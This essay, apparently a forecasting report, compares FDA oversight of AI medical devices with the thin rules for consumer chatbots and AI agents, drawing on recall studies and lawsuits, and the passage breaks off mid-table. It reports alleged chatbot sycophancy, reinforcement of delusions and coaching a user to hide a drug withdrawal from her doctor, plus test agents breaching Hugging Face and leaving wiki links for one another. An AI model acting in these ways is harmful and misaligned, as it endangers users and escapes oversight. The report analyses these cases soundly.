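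Suppose that a company sells software that looks for strokes on brain scans. Its plan allows it to retrain the model for a new make of scanner and send the new version straight to hospitals if that version finds at least 92% of the strokes in 500 fresh scans. Using the software to look for tumours would need a new application, because the plan doesn't cover it.

This is stricter than letting the company update its model at will, and more practical than fully reviewing every new version. But the FDA approves the test in advance and doesn't examine each result before release. If the 500 scans came from hospitals with unusually clear images, every later version could pass and still miss strokes elsewhere.

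### Software that escapes review

In 2016 Congress removed some medical software from the legal definition of a device. Decision-support software falls outside it if it meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a continuous heart trace;
- it displays or analyses medical information;
- it supports a health professional's decisions about a patient's care;
- it explains its recommendations well enough for the professional to check them independently.

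The FDA relaxed its policy on this software on 6 January 2026, without first asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the new guidance with the 2022 version, which treated software as a device if it gave a doctor one recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now intends not to enforce the rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It also gives examples of risk scores against which it will not enforce the rules, such as one that predicts future heart trouble from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same program would need review if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

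Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Gonzalez and Newberger see a push towards deregulation and question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the agency has kept its interpretation of the statute and changed only what it enforces. The distinction matters to a forecaster mainly because the FDA could reverse the policy without a new law. The guidance leaves "clinically appropriate" undefined. For now, the software reaches doctors without review. The exemption covers only tools for professionals, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers.

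A second guidance from the same day, the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), covers low-risk products for healthy living, such as fitness trackers. The agency doesn't intend to check whether these products count as medical devices or, if they do, to enforce the rules on advance review, manufacturing quality and injury reports. Wearables can now qualify even if they estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose, as long as they don't pierce the skin and the company doesn't offer the readings for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA had earlier told Whoop, which makes fitness bands, that estimating blood pressure was inherently diagnostic.

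Whether a product counts as a medical device or a wellness product depends largely on what its maker claims. An app that tracks sleep and exercise can qualify as a wellness product if its maker says that these habits may help people live well with anxiety. The same app would be a device if its maker said it treated an anxiety disorder. General-purpose chatbots mostly stay outside device law for a similar reason, although many people ask them for medical advice.

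The FDA has yet to authorise a device that uses generative AI, the technology behind those chatbots. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counted 1,614 devices on the agency's list in September 2026, and none used generative AI. In August the FDA (2026) asked for advice on how to assess generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. Its discussion paper would grade them by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the idea but wants refinements. The FDA has not settled the rules, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper has drawn more than 500 comments.

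In the European Union, private certification companies called notified bodies do much of the checking. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs a certificate from one of them, based partly on an evaluation of clinical evidence. Manufacturers must issue public "field safety notices" when they correct a safety problem in a device already sold. The AI Act will later add more requirements.

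### The scores

The table applies the eight-question rubric to each American route, and to wellness products that the FDA has chosen not to regulate.

| Question | Premarket approval | De Novo | 510(k) | Exempt wellness product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proof of safety before use | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Numerical safety target | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Limits on operation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Trained operators | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
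| 5. Control of later changes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6. Compulsory reporting | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 7. Independent investigation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8. Power to withdraw | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total out of 16** | **11** | **9** | **8** | **2** |

The first score for 510(k) clearance is debatable. The FDA examines evidence about the specific product, but much of the safety case rests on the predicate, so the lower score applies. Devices have no equivalent of aviation's one-in-a-billion target, although trials for premarket approval often set an acceptable complication rate for an individual product. Doctors have general training and can legally use a device for purposes its label doesn't mention.

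Reporting is the strongest part of the regime. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they recurred. The system for withdrawing devices is weaker than it looks. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, by Chen, Teng and colleagues, explains that companies start most recalls voluntarily and that the FDA orders one only in rare cases. It also cites earlier research that found recalls often take a long time to begin, with Philips's sleep apnoea machines as the example.

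Nearly all AI devices go through 510(k) clearance, so 8 is the fairest single score for medical devices. If the five questions about prevention count double, that score becomes 12 out of 26, compared with 26 for aviation and 23 for nuclear power.

The rubric does not cover the regulator's staffing. Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency had become less able to handle AI devices. One unit that tested these devices had about 40 AI scientists in early 2025, then lost about 15 to layoffs and departures. Another, which wrote policy on digital devices, lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff. Two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. The health department replied that standards had not changed and that the FDA was still recruiting. According to IntuitionLabs, the FDA authorised 295 AI devices in 2025, compared with six in 2015. If the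 cuts have weakened reviews, recalls of devices authorised since 2025 should eventually show it, but the two main recall studies stop in 2024.

### Does thin evidence predict recalls?

So few AI devices have come through De Novo or premarket approval that comparing the three routes would reveal little. Researchers have instead compared devices by the clinical evidence behind them.

Lee and colleagues checked 950 AI devices on the FDA's list against the agency's recall database in November 2024. They sorted the devices by whether the FDA's summaries reported no clinical validation, a test on existing patient data, or a trial that followed new patients. Sixty of the devices had a total of 182 recall events. A recall that covered several devices counted once for each, so the number of separate faults was smaller. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the events, and lost or delayed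 functions caused 44.

Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device before 2020. Lee and colleagues found a stronger link with company ownership, with 5.9 times the odds of a recall for devices from publicly traded companies (2.4 to 14.6).

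Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices generally. Recent growth in AI devices inflates that share, because a device that the FDA cleared in early 2024 could only have had an early recall by November. The study's survival estimates, which allow for differences in follow-up, still show an early peak. Only about 3.4% of all AI devices had a first recall in year one, but the rate then fell to roughly 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. Many faults therefore seem to be present when a device reaches hospitals, or to appear soon after.

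*PROACTIVE-AI*, a later project to predict recalls, found that the number of patients in a device's trials was its most useful predictor. But it uses the dataset that Lee and colleagues compiled, so its agreement with their findings adds little evidence.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a better check on the earlier study, although most of the devices in the two studies must be the same. It followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that companies had recalled 43 of them. The raw figures support the earlier study. Companies had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those for which the information was missing.

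Most of that threefold gap disappeared when the team adjusted for other characteristics. The hazard ratio for devices with missing information was 1.39, meaning that such a device, if still on the market, was 39% more likely to be recalled at any given time than a similar one with a study. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no effect or a large one. The team described missing information as increasing risk because its model gave at least an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1, a looser standard than most medical studies use.

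The kind of product mattered more. Devices that combined software with hardware had a hazard ratio of 4.45 compared with software alone, with an interval of 1.92 to 10.66, which excludes 1. An AI-enabled scanner can fail in many ways that software alone can't. Companies have recalled products on the FDA's AI list because of a faulty locking mechanism and because lubricating grease left marks on images of the head.

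This points to a likely confounder in the earlier result. Large, publicly traded companies make many of the scanners, and they can often get a new model cleared on laboratory tests alone. Their products would tend to have no clinical validation and many recalls, even if better trials would have prevented none of those recalls. Of ownership and hardware, Lee and colleagues adjusted only for ownership and Ren and colleagues only for hardware, so each study omitted the factor that mattered most in the other.

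Big companies also sell more units. If a fault appears once in 100,000 scans, thousands of hospitals using the product will probably find it, but ten hospitals may never see it. Public companies made 53% of the devices in the 2025 study but 98.7% of the recalled units. Neither study adjusted for how much each device was used.

Radiology accounts for 692 of the 903 devices in the 2026 study, so the results mostly describe medical imaging and are harder to generalise to other AI devices. Radiology devices had a raw recall rate of 4.3%, compared with 6.2% for all other specialties combined, but their adjusted hazard ratio was 1.52, with an interval from 0.84 to 5.20. Because the estimate changed direction after adjustment and the interval is wide, the study can't show whether radiology software is more or less prone to recall. Imaging software is also easy to test on stored scans, so specialty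 may affect both the evidence a company collects and the faults that users notice.

The second study may understate the effect of poor evidence, though, because its model adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers had reported. Poor testing may let a faulty device onto the market, where the fault leads to complaints and then a recall. In that case, adjusting for the complaints removes part of the effect. The statistical method also pulls uncertain estimates towards no effect by design. Thin clinical evidence probably raises the risk of recall, but by much less than the raw threefold gap.

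### What a recall measures

In a recall, a company removes or corrects a product that breaks the law the FDA enforces. A recall can happen without anyone being hurt, and the correction may be a software update. Recalls are partly a sign that safety checks are working, since a careful company that looks for faults may recall more products than a careless one.

The stated causes of recalls also come mainly from the manufacturers' own quality systems, and the FDA's role is to check that the reasoning makes sense. Chen and colleagues found that device design and software design accounted for half of the recalls of AI devices. If the stated causes are right, many of the faults existed before sale, when a stricter review might have found them.

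The FDA doesn't enforce injury reporting for exempt wellness products, so a dangerous sleep tracker could be absent from its records. The recall studies therefore compare devices that had some evidence with devices that had less, all of them under FDA review. They don't cover software that skipped review completely, which is closer to a consumer chatbot's situation.

Tinglong Dai, who led the 2025 study, told MedTech Dive that companies don't run clinical trials because the rules don't require them. He suggested that the FDA should be able to revoke a clearance after five years if the company still has no public clinical data or other proof that the device works in practice. This change would also give researchers a better test, because they could compare the same type of device before and after it.

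### The TruDi case

Injury reports are closer than recalls to what a forecaster wants to count, but they are even harder to interpret. The best-known example is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the product. The machine-learning software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and plots the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

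TruDi had been on sale for about three years by then, and the FDA had received eight reports about it, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Reuters found at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events after the change. They describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in operations where the system allegedly gave the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument. In one case a surgeon punctured the base of the patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

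Both stroke patients have sued in Texas, and one alleges that Acclarent accepted a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and Acclarent denies them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent and TruDi in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the system or its AI and any injury.

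Reports increased from fewer than three a year to about 25, but they don't include how many operations surgeons performed with TruDi in each period. If its use grew ninefold, the rate per operation would not have changed. Reporting habits may have changed too, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one event. Sinus surgeons work close to the brain and the carotid arteries, so punctures and strokes can happen without any navigation system. The same surgeon performed both operations that ended in strokes, which makes it harder to separate the software's effect from that of everything else the operations had in common.

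It is also unclear whether the learned part of the software was at fault. Most of the reports concern the position of instruments, while Acclarent described the AI as mapping anatomy and planning a path. An error in the map could make an instrument appear to be in the wrong place, but so could faulty tracking equipment or a patient who moved. Investigators would need the software version and position logs for each operation, and the number of operations before and after the change, to determine the cause. The files may contain some of this, but court orders keep part of the evidence confidential.

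Across all the devices on the FDA's AI list, Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025. At least 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Even those reports may not reflect a device error. Medtronic reviewed 16 reports that its AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses, and concluded that the device had missed only one. It did not fully explain what had happened in the other cases, so outsiders cannot verify its conclusion.

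A forecaster should record the TruDi injuries as documented harms in which AI's role is unproved. Both stroke patients survived, so those cases would not meet the lower threshold of one death even if a court found the AI at fault. The FDA's files include reports of one death and 30 injuries for the 691 AI devices it had cleared by July 2023, but those reports can't establish cause either.

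## Consumer chatbots: what guards users and what harms are on record

General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside medical device rules, so their users rely on the companies' own safeguards, a few new laws and the threat of lawsuits.

### The companies' own safeguards

OpenAI's ChatGPT is the most popular chatbot, and most of the lawsuits concern it. Users must be at least 13, and those under 18 need a parent's permission, according to the Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying it’s hurting kids* (2026). The chatbot is supposed to direct people in crisis to a helpline. OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025, began estimating users' ages from their behaviour in early 2026 and introduced a version for teenagers that August. In October the watchdog Common Sense Media said some of the teen version's protections didn't work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict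 ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product.

Character Technologies went further. It runs Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and in November 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended conversations.

OpenAI has also published some of its testing. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so these shares came to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Some people in a group that large will die by suicide whatever a chatbot tells them.

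The same publication reported a test on more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. An updated model responded as OpenAI wanted in 91% of them, up from 77% for the previous version. A forecaster can't apply the 9% failure rate to the 1.2 million, because OpenAI chose unusually hard cases. OpenAI also wrote the test and set the standard for passing it. The clinicians it consulted agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about which responses were acceptable, so even an outside examiner would struggle to set a precise standard.

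### Which rules apply before release

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer-service bots, among others. A general assistant such as ChatGPT arguably fits the definition, though its maker could dispute that. New York's law on AI companions took effect two months before SB 243. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The companies included OpenAI, Character Technologies, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet.

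| Rule | Before or at release | During use | After a breach or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a summary of their own assessment of catastrophic risks | No duty to protect individual users | Developers report critical safety incidents to the state |
| California's SB 243 | The operator must have and publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm | Notice that the chatbot is AI, where users could be misled; break reminders every three hours for known minors | Injured users can sue |
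| New York's companion law | The operator must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts | Notice that the companion isn't human, repeated every three hours | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | The provider must design the chatbot to tell people that it is AI, unless that is obvious | The notice must appear by the first interaction | Fines |
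| FTC inquiry | Nothing | Companies must answer the FTC's questions | The answers may lead to enforcement |
| Consumer protection and liability law | Nothing specific to chatbots | Companies must not mislead users | Courts can award damages and order changes |

The California and New York companion laws require operators to have a protocol before they offer the product, but nobody has to approve the protocol or test whether it works. From July 2027, SB 243 will also require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but it won't require them to report deaths.

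The reminders may reach few of the people they are meant for. OpenAI told the Associated Press that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, so a notice after three hours would appear only in unusually long sessions. Those sessions may well be the most dangerous, but someone can have months of harmful conversations without any of them lasting three hours.

### The score

SB 53's duties concern catastrophes and would not normally cover a suicide after a long conversation with a chatbot. The table therefore gives the American rules two scores as of December 2026, one for harm to individual users and one for catastrophes. The scores include California's laws because many of the largest developers have to follow them.

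| Question | Harm to individual users | Catastrophic harm | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proof of safety before use | 0 | 1 | Developers assess only catastrophic risks, and do so themselves |
| 2. Numerical safety target | 0 | 0 | No law sets one |
| 3. Limits on operation | 1 | 1 | Users can easily ignore the terms of use and age rules |
| 4. Trained operators | 0 | 0 | Almost anyone can use a chatbot |
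| 5. Control of later changes | 0 | 1 | SB 53 requires a new assessment after a substantial change |
| 6. Compulsory reporting | 0 | 1 | SB 53 covers only certain incidents |
| 7. Independent investigation | 1 | 1 | The FTC and state attorneys general investigate companies, but nobody has to investigate each death |
| 8. Power to withdraw | 1 | 1 | The company can retire a model at once; regulators' powers are slow and untested |
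| **Total out of 16** | **3** | **6** | |

For most purposes, 3 is the better score to use, because almost all documented chatbot harms have involved individual users. It is one point above an exempt wellness product and five below a medical device with 510(k) clearance. When the five questions about prevention count double, chatbots score 4 out of 26 for individual harm and 9 for catastrophic harm, compared with 12 for medical devices. Chatbots score below medical devices whichever method the forecaster uses.

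### How a conversation can become dangerous

Harm from a chatbot often builds up over weeks, with no single message that a safety check would obviously catch. It usually begins as private conversations become frequent. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), at MIT and OpenAI, ran a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. People who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence, and less socialising with others. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

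Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 people, participants who had a single exchange with a sycophantic model about a personal dispute were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the sycophantic version more, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep it. The experiments tested quarrels between ordinary people, so they didn't measure how much agreement harms someone who is suicidal or delusional.

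*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that situation. It tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns each, in which a simulated user becomes steadily more delusional and moves towards a harmful act. The models offered a safety intervention, such as suggesting professional help, in only about a third of the turns that called for one. In 51 of the 128 conversations, they never offered one. The models did worse when the user only hinted at what they planned to do.

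Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI acknowledged this in a post in August 2025, on the day the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued it over his suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the post as a list of safeguards the company hoped to improve. OpenAI wrote that parts of a model's safety training may degrade over long exchanges, so a chatbot might correctly suggest a helpline at the first mention of suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

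In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer and colleagues (2026) paired nine consumer chatbots with simulated users who had 30 different psychiatric profiles, and scored 810 conversations turn by turn on 13 kinds of risk. Risk usually accumulated over several turns instead of appearing suddenly, although newer models did better. The study produced just over 90,000 ratings, or about nine turns per conversation if every turn was scored on every risk. These conversations were much shorter than the months of messages in some lawsuits.

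Length would matter even if a safeguard never weakened. Suppose that it works 95% of the time and that its failures are independent. Over 100 risky messages, the chance that it works every time is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%.

Even a safeguard that worked on 99% of messages would have only a 37% chance of working on all 100. Most single failures do no harm, but a high pass rate on separate messages is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe for someone who returns every night. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 14-year-old Character.AI user who died by suicide, and argues that a relationship with a chatbot can end in harm even if no single turn crosses a safety threshold. It therefore recommends that developers test entire sessions and alert someone when a user is in danger.

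Chatbot users usually have nobody who can do what a therapist or doctor can: notice a change between appointments, consult a colleague or call for help. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) asked 13 clinicians to rate the risk of 30 questions about suicide, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. The chatbots' behaviour matched the clinicians' judgement for questions of very low or very high risk, but was inconsistent for those in between. Each question was asked in isolation, so the study did not test whether the chatbots would pick up on what a user had said earlier.

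A general-purpose chatbot can discuss almost any subject. A user can move from homework to loneliness to medication in one conversation without switching to a product with different rules. A medical device can be tested for its intended use, but nobody can list every use of a chatbot, so developers can test only a sample and may miss dangerous uses.

### Deaths by suicide: Garcia and Raine

The 14-year-old whose case Jiao and colleagues discuss was Sewell Setzer III. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies and Google in Florida in October 2024. She alleged that a Character.AI character had drawn him into an intense and sexualised relationship and that the product did not respond adequately when he mentioned suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims continue and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.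 In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and those of several other families, without disclosing the terms. No court has decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death.

Adam Raine, aged 16, died in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI, and their law firm calls the case the first wrongful death suit against the company (Edelson, 2026). The parents allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and offered to draft a suicide note, according to *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (Claims Journal, 2025). Bloomberg Government reported that they also allege OpenAI had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

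OpenAI denied responsibility in a November 2025 court filing. It argued that Adam had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If both sides describe the messages accurately, the safeguard worked many times but failed in some of the exchanges that mattered most, which weakens the last argument.

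Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. California courts have since brought many of the ChatGPT cases together. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) considers the legal theories in such cases untested, and no jury appears to have decided whether ChatGPT caused a death.

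### The suits of October 2026

On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that it designed ChatGPT to seem agreeable and compassionate, and that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. The states want penalties and changes to ChatGPT. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

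The states rely on consumer protection law, so their cases may depend more on whether OpenAI misled people about safety than on what caused each death. The states also accuse the company of creating a public nuisance (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that its protections for teenagers go beyond those of many other AI products. All the incidents the states describe may predate the teen version of August 2026, though the states doubt that the current product is any safer.

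Florida had sued first, in June, and its attorney general seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. A group of 42 states, led by New York, is investigating the company. Suits like these can eventually change a product. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed in August 2026 to stronger protections for children in a settlement worth up to $18 billion. But that settlement came more than two years after the states sued in 2023, and a chatbot model may last less than two years.

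Two days after the eight states sued, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more cases. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. His family's lawyers allege that over three months ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. They describe him as healthy, with no history of mental illness, and say that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. This account comes only from the plaintiffs' side so far, but if the evidence supports it, it would weaken the common defence that users were already in crisis. The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis. Both are recovering, so their cases fall below the threshold of one death.

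### Alleged help with violence

The record also includes people who harmed others. In August 2025, a man in Connecticut killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself. A lawsuit filed by the law firm Hagens Berman alleges that GPT-4o led to both deaths and that OpenAI bypassed safety steps before releasing the model. These claims are unproved. OpenAI has called the deaths heartbreaking.

In *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), Elizabeth Mall alleges that ChatGPT "actively assisted and encouraged" the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, in which two people died. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible and says it gave only factual answers available from public sources. In a third case, a plaintiff known as Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed a stalker's delusions and helped him plan violence. Doe wants a court to stop ChatGPT from producing psychological assessments of identifiable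 people, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

The deadliest of these cases is the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. The province sued OpenAI in September. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content, but didn't tell the police because it saw no credible and imminent threat. It has since lowered its threshold for contacting them. OpenAI's monitoring detected the danger, but the company failed to act on it further because no rule required it to report what it knew. Therapists in many places, by contrast, have a legal duty to act when a patient threatens someone. The number of dead and seriously injured was still below the upper threshold of more than 50 in one event.

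Public databases make these cases look more official than the evidence justifies. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* is one entry in an automated monitor, and AI wrote its summary and its reasons for calling the events an incident. It lists more than 30 articles, but many repeat a single Wall Street Journal report, and one is a guide to using other apps with ChatGPT. Jiao and colleagues took 1,143 of the 1,331 child-related incidents in their study from the same monitor, though two people checked and coded each incident.

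### The Wan case

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old Seattle resident with epilepsy, had taken the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine for years. When Amazon told her it was eliminating her job, she worried that the drug affected her speech and would hurt her in interviews. Her parents' complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave her a plan to go from 400 milligrams a day to none in about 25 days, beginning on 16 January 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). KIRO 7's *Seattle woman’s family sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT coached her off medication* (2026) reports that no doctor had recommended this.

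She had seizures and other symptoms as the dose fell. The family alleges that ChatGPT described them as part of her recovery and sped up the reductions. Before she saw her doctor on 29 January, ChatGPT allegedly advised her not to mention the plan. She declined a blood test that would have measured the drug, and ChatGPT praised that decision. She died on or about 12 February, roughly two days after the original plan was due to end.

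The FDA's label for the drug recommends reducing the dose over at least two weeks, by about half each week, unless safety requires a faster withdrawal. The 25-day plan was longer than that minimum, so the schedule itself may not be the strongest evidence against ChatGPT. But the label describes how to stop the drug after someone has decided that the patient should. Following it doesn't make stopping safe for someone whose seizures the drug is controlling. A doctor who knew her history needed to decide whether she should stop, and someone needed to change the plan when seizures appeared.

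The table follows the same steps under three sets of rules.

| Step | A doctor | An approved device for patients | ChatGPT, as alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to stop | A licensed prescriber weighs the reason for stopping against the patient's seizure history | The label says which patients may use it | The user's request was enough |
| Setting the schedule | The prescriber follows or justifies departing from the drug's label | The FDA reviews evidence that the software works as intended | The model wrote a schedule that nobody reviewed |
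| Watching for trouble | Appointments and, where useful, blood tests | Warnings tell the patient when to stop and seek help | The chatbot explained the symptoms away and praised the refusal of a test |
| Changing the plan | The doctor records a reason and remains responsible | The device stays within limits set before release | The chatbot sped up the reductions |
| After a death | A medical board can investigate, and the family can sue | The maker must report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that the device may have contributed | The family can sue |

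Wan already had a doctor, an appointment and the offer of a blood test, and if the allegations are true, the chatbot helped her get around all three. A weakly regulated product can therefore make the safeguards of a much more strictly regulated field ineffective, and the death will still be recorded as a chatbot harm. Neither a doctor nor a medical device would have guaranteed her safety, because patients stop taking drugs without telling anyone, and most devices with 510(k) clearance reach the market without a trial on patients.

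ChatGPT also had many chances to change course during her conversations. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) reports that The New York Times found she had raised concerns about the withdrawal at least 158 times. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but most of the time it didn't. A safeguard that required human help after the first seizure, or after the tenth time she expressed doubt, would have had time to work.

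The medical examiner recorded the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which kills about one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy each year, including some who take their medication. Uncontrolled seizures are the main known risk factor. The level of lamotrigine in her blood after death was 0.64 micrograms per millilitre, about a fifth of the lower limit of the laboratory's normal range. This low level and the seizures during the withdrawal make it plausible that the lower dose contributed to her death. How much ChatGPT contributed is unclear, because Wan wanted to reduce the dose and might have tried to do so without it.

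Her parents also allege that ChatGPT was practising medicine without a licence (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose in May 2025, make the same claim in a May 2026 suit. They allege that ChatGPT gave him personalised advice on combining drugs (PPC Land, 2026). They also rely on a state law that bars AI from appearing to give advice from a licensed medical professional (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*). If a court accepted either argument, chatbots could come under some of medicine's rules without any new law.

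OpenAI called Wan's case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said she had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. It gave a similar reply in the Nelson case. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, almost two years after releasing the model and about a day after Wan died. It had announced the retirement in January, and no regulator had ordered it. The family's claims have not been tested in court, so a forecaster should record her death as a documented harm in which ChatGPT's contribution is alleged but unproved.

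## AI agents: harms in consumer use and in companies' own tests

Bowen Wan's family blames ChatGPT for advice that she acted on herself. An agent can also perform actions itself, such as deleting files, sending money or logging in to accounts.

### When software acts instead of advising

An agent that tidies someone's inbox needs access to it, and that access usually lets it delete messages as well as read them. A chatbot's bad answer does nothing until a person acts on it, so the user serves as an informal last check. An agent keeps that check only if it asks for approval before each important step, and people who have to approve hundreds of steps will probably stop reading the requests.

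Agents can also work too fast for anyone to check. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, or about one every ten seconds over 48 hours.

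Hugging Face had not chosen to use those agents, and neither had a high-school teacher who ran a chemistry wiki. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents edited the wiki almost 30 times between May and July, leaving links to help each other with tasks. People can avoid most of a chatbot's risks by not using it, but they can still be affected by an agent that another company runs.

### The rules, and two scores

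Agents sold to the public should be scored separately from agents that developers run internally, in training or in tests before release. Released agents face much the same American rules as chatbots, but state laws on companion chatbots deal with emotional conversations and have little bearing on software that manages files or money.

In older industries, regulators control testing as well as sale. An aircraft maker needs an experimental certificate from the FAA before it flies a new design, and the certificate limits where and how the aircraft can fly. A company that wants to try a high-risk medical device on patients normally needs the FDA's permission first. AI developers need no comparable permission to test a new model.

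California's SB 53 comes closest to regulating this stage. It requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the framework, risk assessment "may" take place during development, which leaves the timing largely to the company.

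The table scores American rules as of December 2026 for harm short of a catastrophe.

| Question | Consumer agents | Internal testing | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
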